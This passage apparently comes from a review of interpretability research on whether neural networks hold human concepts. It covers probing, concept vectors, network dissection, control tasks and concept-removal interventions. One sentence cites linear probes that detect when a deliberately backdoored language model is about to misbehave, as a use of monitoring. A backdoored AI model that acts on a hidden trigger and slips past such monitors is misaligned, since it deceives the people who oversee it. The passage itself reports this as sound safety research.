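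The experimenters recruited 150 people and excluded six for being very slow. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also got the LLM explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. All trained on electrical circuits with one faulty part. They then chose the first test to run in 15 new puzzles, five each about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. Scores ran from 0 for a useless test to 1 for the best available.

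The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started out strongest, the expert explanations beat examples alone on circuits (p = 0.046), but the LLM explanations did not (p = 0.75). The LLM judges had rated the LLM explanations above hand-made templates from earlier studies, apparently because they were fuller. Ai and colleagues suspect that the extra length kept the LLM explanations from helping learners.

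The overall result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the subgroup finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The groups that received explanations also saw highlights in their feedback that the others didn't, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the text helped. Halving the suspects is also an old idea, and the study measured how well a lesson works, not whether anyone already had the concept.

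### Stand-ins for human concepts

Most comparisons between people and models don't test people, or test them on something simpler. They use a proxy for human concepts: a set of labels, a record of what experts did, or similarity judgements, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out. Any of these proxies can credit people with a concept they lack or miss one they have.

| Human proxy | A known concept looks unknown | An unknown concept looks known |
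|---|---|---|
| Label sets | Nobody labelled it. A feature for *dog or wolf* has no good match if the list contains only *dog* and *wolf*. | It coincides with a label in the test data. A texture nobody has noticed matches *wolf* if only the wolves have it. |
| Recorded expert behaviour | Experts know the idea but avoid acting on it, perhaps because it is too risky. | Experts made the same choices for another reason, such as stopping a threat. |
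| Similarity judgements | People know the distinction but don't use it. Someone who knows that whales are mammals may still pair a whale with a shark. | People group the tested items as the model does, but by colour where the model uses something unfamiliar. |

A completeness score can partly check whether a set of labels leaves out concepts that matter to a model's output. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) warns that several listed concepts may be mildly related to the output while the one that matters most is missing. Its score divides the best accuracy a classifier can reach using only the listed concepts by the model's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. If the model is right 90% of the time, the classifier 50% and random guessing 10%, the score is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.5. Omitting a single concept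 can reduce the score to 0. For example, this happens when a model's output depends on whether an odd number of coin flips came up heads and the list includes all the flips but one. A low score shows that the list has left something out, but the missing concept could be one that any child knows.

LLMs are becoming another proxy for people. Kim and colleagues recommend them as a fast, cheap substitute while a method is in development, though they want real people to learn in the end. When Hong and Roth compared one such substitute with their participants, its yes-or-no predictions matched the person's only about 60% of the time. An LLM has also read far more than any one person, so its success is weak evidence of what a given person knows.

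### Not yet known, or impossible to learn

"No person has this concept yet" and "no person could learn it" are different claims that require different tests. If one person can use the concept without being taught it, both claims are false. If people can use the concept only after a lesson, it is learnable but may have been unknown before. So a study of whether a concept is new has to test people before teaching them, and should choose the people most likely to have it already.

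The participants in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment could not learn a certain relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly when given the definition that a program had learned. If the experiment had used only examples, the concept might have seemed too hard for people. A positive $E_{ex}$ can therefore refute a claim that people cannot learn a concept. Human proxies (labels, old games and similarity judgements) cannot refute such a claim, because they reflect what people already know or do. They are evidence only about whether a concept is new.

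Failure after a lesson is much harder to interpret, because a chess student who fails to learn a concept in an afternoon might learn it in a year. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) notes that experiments on learning new words usually give people only tens of examples, and that the results may reflect the languages they already speak. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that the order of the lessons also matters.

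To show that nobody could ever learn a concept, we would need an argument about human limits. Michie supposed that there is a "human window" of comprehension, which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as set by how much the brain can compute and store. But people also use notes, diagrams and computers, and a concept too large for working memory in one form may fit once somebody finds a shorter way to express it. After the Island Game study, Ai and colleagues left open how to test whether something cannot be explained.

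## When a model can be said to have a concept

Experimenters can't switch off a person's concept of *beak* to see what else goes wrong, so the nearest equivalent is brain damage. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, cites evidence that people with Alzheimer's disease who get an item wrong in one task, such as naming, tend to get the same item wrong in others, such as sorting or defining. Researchers can do this kind of damage to a neural network on purpose, then undo it and try something else.

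Most proposals for when a model has a concept require more than correct answers, though how much more is disputed. The philosopher Nicholas Shea sees no strong consensus on what a representation is, but he finds that many explanations share the core idea of internal states that correlate with or correspond to things in the world and that interact in internal processes that serve a task.

### Activation, use and error

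Freiesleben says that a part $U$ of a model represents a learned concept $C$ if it meets two conditions:

1. **Coactivation:** $U$ activates when the model receives instances of $C$.
2. **Functional role:** removing or manipulating $U$ removes or changes the role that $C$ plays in the model's prediction.

For addition, $U$ would be something that activates every time the network adds. Without it, the network would fail at common sums it used to get right. The definition involves no claim about minds. Freiesleben compares the way $U$ represents a concept to the way $m$ represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, where increasing $m$ increases the predicted pull.

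Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property $Z$, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about $Z$.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$ for some input.

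Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, and turns each one into an experiment. For information, researchers train a probe on the activations $h$ and test it on new inputs. A successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

which is how much knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$.

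To test whether the model uses $Z$, they alter $h$ so that probes for $Z$ become less certain while probes for other properties predict nearly the same as before. If the model uses $Z$, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it was using the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two close to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would show that the edit had disturbed something, but not that the model had been using grammatical number.

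The third experiment tests a suspected cause of a model's mistake. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits BERT's activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

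Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the information condition almost unchanged and splits the use condition into three. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman considers these four conditions, which do not include misrepresentation, jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

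Harding includes the third criterion, misrepresentation, because people need to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, and a wrong representation is one source of failure. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who holds a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who only uses highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. A representation explains nothing until we know how the system uses it, so Yetman sees no reason to make misrepresentation a criterion.

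This is a good argument against equating error with failure, but Harding's criterion requires only that a representation could be wrong, and both of these maps could be. The possibility of error also helps to settle which concept a model has. A feature that fires on both dogs and wolves might be *dog*, misapplied to wolves, or *dog or wolf*, applied correctly. Showing that the feature carries information and that the model uses it doesn't settle which, but Harding's experiment can. Suppose the task is to pick out dogs. If editing the activations for a wolf so that they no longer signal *dog* improves the output, the feature was misrepresenting the wolf.

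Whether the feature makes a mistake by responding to a wolf depends on the task, since it makes none in a task that groups dogs with wolves. Yetman also objects to this task dependence, because having a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one route. This is a drawback, but a researcher who drops the criterion needs another way to tell whether a feature represents *dog* or *dog or wolf*.

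### Four hard cases

The three sets of conditions give the same result for information that a network never uses and for concepts spread over many units, but different results for lookup tables and for stand-ins that work only in familiar conditions.

| Case | Freiesleben | Harding | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property, but the network never uses it | Fails functional role | Fails use | Fails role |
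| The concept is spread over thousands of units | Can pass, if the units together count as the part | Can pass, since the whole pattern carries the information | Can pass, since the state can span many units |
| A lookup table gives perfect answers | Passes on a literal reading | Fails information if the entries have unrelated codes | Fails, unless similar inputs share entries |
| A stand-in works only in the training domain | Can pass within the domain | Can pass for that task, though it may be indeterminate what the stand-in represents | Depends on which behaviour needs explaining |

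**Unused information.** A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't represent or use that property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption to the contrary behind some probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, challenge this assumption using Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But if the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list. The probe, rather than the model, would then represent the board.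 Barez and colleagues point out that information can also be left over from earlier processing without any later layer accessing it.

Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts, but allows the "part" of a model that represents a concept to be a combination of elements. His doubts are based partly on an image network in which researchers linked up to 37 units to *airplane*. They linked a unit to a concept if the region where the unit was most active overlapped by at least 4% with the region people had labelled. In a follow-up, removing units lowered performance on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. This inference is risky because units can be redundant, in which case removing all of them would have a much larger effect than removing a few.

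Allowing combinations creates another problem. The entire first layer of an image network activates for airplanes, and the network can't recognize them without it. But the network can't recognize anything else without it either, so the layer shouldn't count as its concept of an airplane. To rule out such cases, the conditions need something like Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged.

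**Lookup tables.** A lookup table stores an answer for every input on its list. If each entry has its own unrelated code, a probe trained on half the entries learns nothing that applies to the other half, so the table fails Harding's information test even though each code identifies its input exactly. Freiesleben's two conditions are easier to satisfy. If we count all the addition entries as one part, that part is active whenever a sum comes in, and deleting it removes the ability to add. But Freiesleben also requires that a learner can solve unfamiliar problems, and a table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12. This objection would not apply to a table that listed every problem anyone could ever set.

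Othello-GPT is evidence that at least some models are not lookup tables like this. Yetman recounts that its developers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. A looser table could handle some new inputs. For example, it could translate "kitty" into French as *chaton* because "kitty" shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman counts the groupings in such a table as representations of spelling. If so, there is no sharp line between looking up an answer and applying a concept.

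Boge argues that current networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in a given set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units that matched *tree*, and as they switched off more of these units, the pictures contained fewer trees. Other units produced faults such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge suggests that the network linked smudges to beds as if both were normal parts of a bedroom, which no person would do. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels and had no concept of a bed.

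The smudges don't show this. The researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges, which suggests that whatever drew the beds was separate. The definition is also very permissive, and Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for *person*, though its designers put it there. A more convincing difference is plasticity. A biology student may start out knowing only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, then connect it to prions, diabetes and much else. Boge doubts that a network trained towards a single fixed objective can enrich its concepts in this way. But he expects the case for real concepts to become stronger as systems take in several kinds of input, which leading models now do.

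A proxy can pass all the other tests within its own domain. If every wolf in the data stands on snow, no intervention can remove the information about wolves and keep the information about snow. Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate here which of the two the activations represent. Yetman thinks the verdict depends on what we want to explain. BERT sometimes follows the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the dog chased the cat" would imply "the cat chased the dog". The rule helps explain BERT's good scores on common datasets where it works. BERT fails on a dataset designed to break the rule, and that failure matters a great deal if the question is whether BERT understands *implies*.

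### Fodor's conditions as software tests

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set five conditions on concepts in 1998. Concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and are constituents of thoughts and of one another. Many are learned, and different people can have the same one. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned every condition except learning into a test, modelled on the small checks that programmers run on software. They left out learning because few people doubt that networks learn.

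The experimenters invented 18 classes of image with names like "dax" and "blick" and generated 1,000 training images of each. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A dax had ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges, and a blick differed only in shape. The experimenters used five image networks, three already trained on large collections of pictures and two trained from scratch. They trained a linear classifier on top of each network to name the class, and probes to detect these features. They removed a feature by deleting the directions in the activations that best separated its values. They set the threshold for high accuracy at 75%, which they acknowledged was arbitrary.

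- **Grounding:** the name should depend on the features that define the class. The models scored about 98%. When colour matched the class in 99% of training images, the pretrained models still got about 75% right on images that broke this link, against 5.6% by chance.
- **Types:** a probe for *vertical* should work on classes it has not seen. Accuracy was above 99% on familiar classes. On new ones it was about 75% when the probe had learned each value from a single class, and higher when it had learned from many.
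- **Modularity:** after the experimenters remove the layout, probes should still detect the shape and the edge. All five models largely passed, although removing one ingredient sometimes damaged the others when the probes had learned from few classes.
- **Causation:** after the experimenters remove the layout, the classifier should be unable to tell apart classes that differ only in layout. All five models failed, with accuracy on the removed ingredient far above chance.

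In the last two results, the probe could no longer find the layout but the classifier still could, probably because the classifier was using information about the layout from elsewhere in the activations. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may have a separate symbol for the combination, and so recognize a dax without relying on *oval* and *horizontal*. They also checked earlier layers, in case the networks assembled the classes there. Ingredients became readable before classes, but in most models the probes and the classifier made different mistakes on individual images until the final layer.

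The removal method could also have caused the failure, because it deletes only linear information. The main results use a single round of deletion, and further rounds damaged every ingredient. The experimenters had also added the classifier themselves, so the test shows which information that classifier relied on, not how the original network worked. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the question about causes remains open.

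Lovering and Pavlick also gave the naming task to 150 people, who saw three examples of each class. The majority answer was right 63% of the time, well below the models' 98%, mostly because people found clean and fuzzy edges hard to tell apart. They don't take this to mean that people lack the concepts, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept *cat*. The same reasoning should apply to a model that does badly.

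### Can behaviour settle it?

Psychologists attribute concepts to animals without looking inside them. A parrot called Alex answered questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, including unfamiliar objects. On an account by the philosophers Newen and Bartels, which Boge draws on, Alex had these concepts if that is the most fruitful explanation of his behaviour. Their standard is fairly demanding. To have the concept *red*, an animal needs a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as *round* and *square*, that it can combine with colours. If a parrot can meet this standard by answering questions, it seems unfair to insist on examining a model's activations before attributing concepts to it when it answers equally well.

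Yetman replies with the example of Maha, a driver whose partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every possible route, or turned right at every junction out of habit in a town where that happens to work. Each method gets the children home, so we can't tell from her success which one she used. If roadworks block one of the right turns, the driver with the map can find another way, but the driver who always turns right may not. Failure is also ambiguous, since enough roadworks will stop even a driver with a perfect map.

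Removing a cue that a model may rely on, such as snow in the background, is itself a behavioural test, and any difference that would ever affect a model's output will show up for some input. But an experimenter has to know which cue to remove, and looking inside the model is often the best way to find out. There is less need for this with people, because they have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so someone who has sorted a thousand animals as we would will probably sort the next one as we would. A network that has learned to look for snow may sort the same thousand correctly and still get the next one wrong.

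No behavioural test could distinguish a person from an imaginary lookup table that gave the same answer as the person to every possible input, but the two would still differ by the internal criteria. Whether the behavioural or the internal standard is better depends on why we are asking. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers, but it matters to a researcher who hopes to learn a new concept from the model, because there is nothing general to learn from a list of answers.

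### What would justify the claim

To justify saying that a model has concept $C$, a finding should say which model and which range of inputs it covers, and contain at least the following:

- **Detection on cases that separate $C$ from its neighbours.** For *beak*, these include turtles.
- **A selective intervention.** Changing the part that carries $C$ should change the outputs that depend on $C$, in the expected direction, and leave others mostly alone.
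- **More than one use.** The same part should matter in several tasks or contexts, because a concept is reusable.

If there is doubt about which of two concepts the model has, researchers also need mistakes that they can fix by correcting the activations.

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting the standard for having a concept. Researchers later found directions in its activations that represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Yetman reports that when they used these directions to switch a piece's owner, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This justifies saying that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but not that it has a general concept of ownership. The model also doesn't always use that representation. Late in the game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its next move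 before the board state.

Several weaker claims need less evidence. A successful probe supports the claim that information about $C$ is decodable at this layer. A selective intervention in one task supports the claim that the model uses information about $C$ in that task. For example, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that altering a model's internal representations of beliefs consistently changed its performance on tests of reasoning about other minds. This is evidence that the model used those representations in the tests, but it doesn't show that the model has the concept *belief*. If the part plays the role of $C$ in familiar conditions but fails elsewhere, the model can be said to have a proxy for $C$. Correct answers alone support the claim that the model behaves as if it had $C$ on similar inputs.

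"The model lacks $C$" is at least as strong a claim as "the model has $C$". A probe may fail because it was too simple or applied to the wrong layer, and an intervention may change nothing because another component compensated. Either result shows only that this method did not detect $C$ in this part of the model.

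## Reading a concept out of a model's activations

Most tests for a human concept in a model start like the search for a *beak* vector described earlier. A researcher records the activations for labelled examples with and without the concept, then fits a linear probe or concept vector to separate them. The researcher then tests the probe or vector on held-out examples. Finally, the researcher changes the activations along the learned direction to see whether the network's output changes as expected. Both high and low scores on the held-out examples can mislead.

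### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used concept vectors to test whether a concept influences a network's output. They named the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Let $f(x)$ be the activations for picture $x$, let $v$ be a concept vector of length 1 for *striped*, and let $h$ be the score that the rest of the network assigns to the class *zebra*. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

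$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

The sensitivity $S(x)$ is positive if moving a picture's activations slightly towards *striped* raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x) > 0$, so if 90 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so 90 tiny positive sensitivities give the same score as 90 large ones.

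Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Passing this test shows that the direction is consistently related to the class, but not that it represents stripes.

Freiesleben gives the example of a concept dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector for *basketball* could then be a vector for *orange*, and new random pictures would be unlikely to expose the mistake, because few of them would be orange. A researcher could add blue basketballs to the basketball pictures and pumpkins to the random ones, but only after thinking of colour as a possible confound. Kim and colleagues met a similar case when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for *CEO*. The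 top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits and ties. They suggest sorting pictures this way to find biases in the examples.

### Matching single units to labels

Network dissection looks for concepts in single units instead of directions. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several image collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with the pixels labelled for each concept, using the same ratio of intersection to union as in the earlier example of dogs and wolves. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio is above 0.04.

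Freiesleben objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that nobody has explained it. Even the best units shown reach only about 0.3. Arithmetic supports the claim that the threshold is low. If the concept and the unit's marked regions each cover 0.5% of all pixels, an overlap of just under 8% of those regions is enough for the unit to pass.

But the ratio can also make a good detector look bad. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, all inside the concept, the unit scores only 0.10. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a later network and found a unit that scored 0.09 for *airplane*. Its peak activation alone could separate airplane pictures from others with 85.6% accuracy, with both groups weighted equally.

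The creators of network dissection report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The 0.04 threshold is therefore acceptable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular unit represents the network's concept of an airplane. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses this threshold, applying it to learned directions in an image network and counting 407 detectors for 269 concepts.

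The results also depend on which labels Broden includes. A unit that matches a familiar concept missing from Broden scores badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. When they showed people the regions that most activated each unit, people accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, where many units respond to objects, but only 37% in the first. People accepted 82% of human-written labels for the first layer, so those units did have recognizable meanings, but Broden had too few suitable colours and textures to describe them.

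### Random labels as a control

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model. In the real task, the probe tagged each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every context, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo was not trained on these random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

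| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes do about equally well on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe does almost as well on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, and the linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence.

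The control can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them predict both real and random tags.

A weakness of control tasks is that a random tag depends only on the word, so the control score reflects how easily the activations reveal the word as well as how much the probe can memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the mistaken assumption that activations can't encode anything useful for a random task.

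A good control therefore has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps that shortcut and removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

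### Why the information is nearly always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a deeper problem. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a property such as a word's part of speech, and $R = f(S)$ the activations that a language model computes for the whole sentence. As before, $I$ stands for mutual information. By a standard result, the data-processing inequality, no computation on $S$ can add information about $T$:

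$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S)).$$

Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then an inverse function $f^{-1}$ can recover the sentence from the activations. Applying the inequality again gives

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(R)) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

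The assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors. If we ignore rounding, two different sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) supports the assumption for current language models. It also cites a proof that transformers, the type of network these models use, almost surely have this property even before training, when their weights are random. By this measure, an untrained network holds as much information about grammar as a trained one.

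If there is no limit on what a probe can compute, its success at decoding a concept from a model's activations is almost no evidence that the model has that concept. For example, if a chess network's activations determine the position on the board, such a probe could decode every fact about that position, including facts that involve concepts no chess player has thought of.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They argue that researchers should always use the best probe available, since a weaker one only underestimates the information. They tested BERT in eleven languages against fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, a word's part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, which the best probe reduced to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, BERT did worse,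 with 0.36 bits remaining compared with 0.23 for fastText. BERT's activations can't contain less information than fastText's if they identify the word, so the Turkish result must come from the limits of the probes and their training data. Pimentel and colleagues therefore urge the field to define how easy a property is to extract, but they don't attempt a definition.

### Information that a limited probe can use

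Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept this proof but deny that probing should measure mutual information. They point out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, yet the plain text is far more useful to anyone without the key. They use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only what a limited family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

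$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R), \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right].$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label, so $H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left by the best probe in $\mathcal{V}$. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and a trained network can score higher than an untrained one.

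This is a good answer to the proof, but it makes every result depend on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. The hypothesis can be wrong, and a linear probe may miss information that the model's later nonlinear layers use. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures ease by the number of bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them, so a complicated probe counts against the representation.

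Conditional probing also separates what a layer adds from what was already in the input. A layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on simple word vectors. Subtracting one score from the other would then make the layer look useless. Hewitt and colleagues instead train two probes, one on the word vectors and the layer together and one on the word vectors with zeros in place of the layer, and take the difference in their scores as the layer's contribution.

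ELMo's two layers provided 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors when measured by simple subtraction. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, a much smaller gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a deeper language model, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers when measured by simple subtraction. Only the information already in the input decayed, while the information added by context remained. A falling probe score can therefore mean that a network is discarding its raw input but keeping what its earlier layers computed.

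### Removing the concept

Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that almost perfectly detected when a deliberately backdoored language model was about to misbehave. Such a monitor only needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses it. Showing that the model uses a concept requires an intervention.

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and removed units by forcing their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for *ski resort* responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

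This result also makes it seem less likely that removing all 37 airplane units would have little effect, as Freiesleben guessed. However, the experimenters chose the ski resort units by how much damage removing them did, not by their labels. The experiment shows that the network relied on a few units for most of its ability to recognize ski resorts, but it doesn't show that the snow unit was the network's concept of snow.

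A concept spread over many units requires a different method. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, delete the directions it relies on, train another on what is left, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. They then check whether BERT can still predict words. As one control, they delete the same number of random directions to see whether any deletion would do as much damage. As another, they supply the correct labels and retrain BERT's final step to see whether the missing property explains the damage.

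Probes correctly identified whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information didn't make BERT's word predictions worse: accuracy was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to establish much. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the experiment shows only that BERT doesn't need them at the layer where they were removed.

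Removing grammatical properties did great damage, but a later study casts doubt on the reason. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared this method with two gentler ones. Mean projection deletes just one direction per class, based on the difference between the average activations for that class and for the rest. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. Its accuracy afterwards was as follows.

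| Property removed | Repeated deletion | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. Repeated deletion had used 779 and 765 projections on activations with only 768 dimensions, so little of them was left. Mean projection used only 41 and 45, and deleting random directions then did almost no harm. This makes the damage from deleting the property much better evidence that BERT uses grammar to predict words. The effect is also far smaller than repeated deletion had suggested. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell by about 15 points instead of 85. LEACE,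 which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

### How interventions mislead

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges an intervention by whether it completely transforms the target property and leaves other properties unchanged. It checks both with separate validation probes, which have the same limitations as any other probe. Linear validation probes, for example, will not detect information that remains in nonlinear form.

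Even perfectly removing a direction may not change a network's behaviour if the network has a backup. Suppose an image network encodes snow along two directions, and either one is enough to recognize a ski resort. Deleting one has no effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

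Removing a concept from a model's activations can also cause errors even if the model doesn't use that concept. Every real word has a part of speech, for example, so an activation vector without that information may be unlike anything the later layers received during training, and they may produce errors just because the vector is unusual. Deleting random directions for comparison is only a partial check, since it may make the vectors unusual in a different way.

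Activation patching reduces this problem by using values from real inputs. To test for grammatical number, a researcher runs the model on "the dogs" and records the part of its activations that lies along the probe's direction. The researcher then inserts that part while the model processes "the dog" and checks whether the model predicts a plural verb. The patched activations may still be a combination that no real sentence produces. The researcher also has to choose the right layer, component and word to patch.

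Adding a concept vector to the activations may also affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway, as Barez and colleagues note. If adding a vector for *striped* makes a network answer "zebra", the vector can influence that answer, but the network may not normally use it to reach that answer. One recent response, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), traces which of a model's features produce the direction that a probe detects, so that researchers can intervene on those features too.

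### When a probe finds nothing

False negatives matter most for human-only concepts, because every claim that a model lacks a concept depends on ruling them out.

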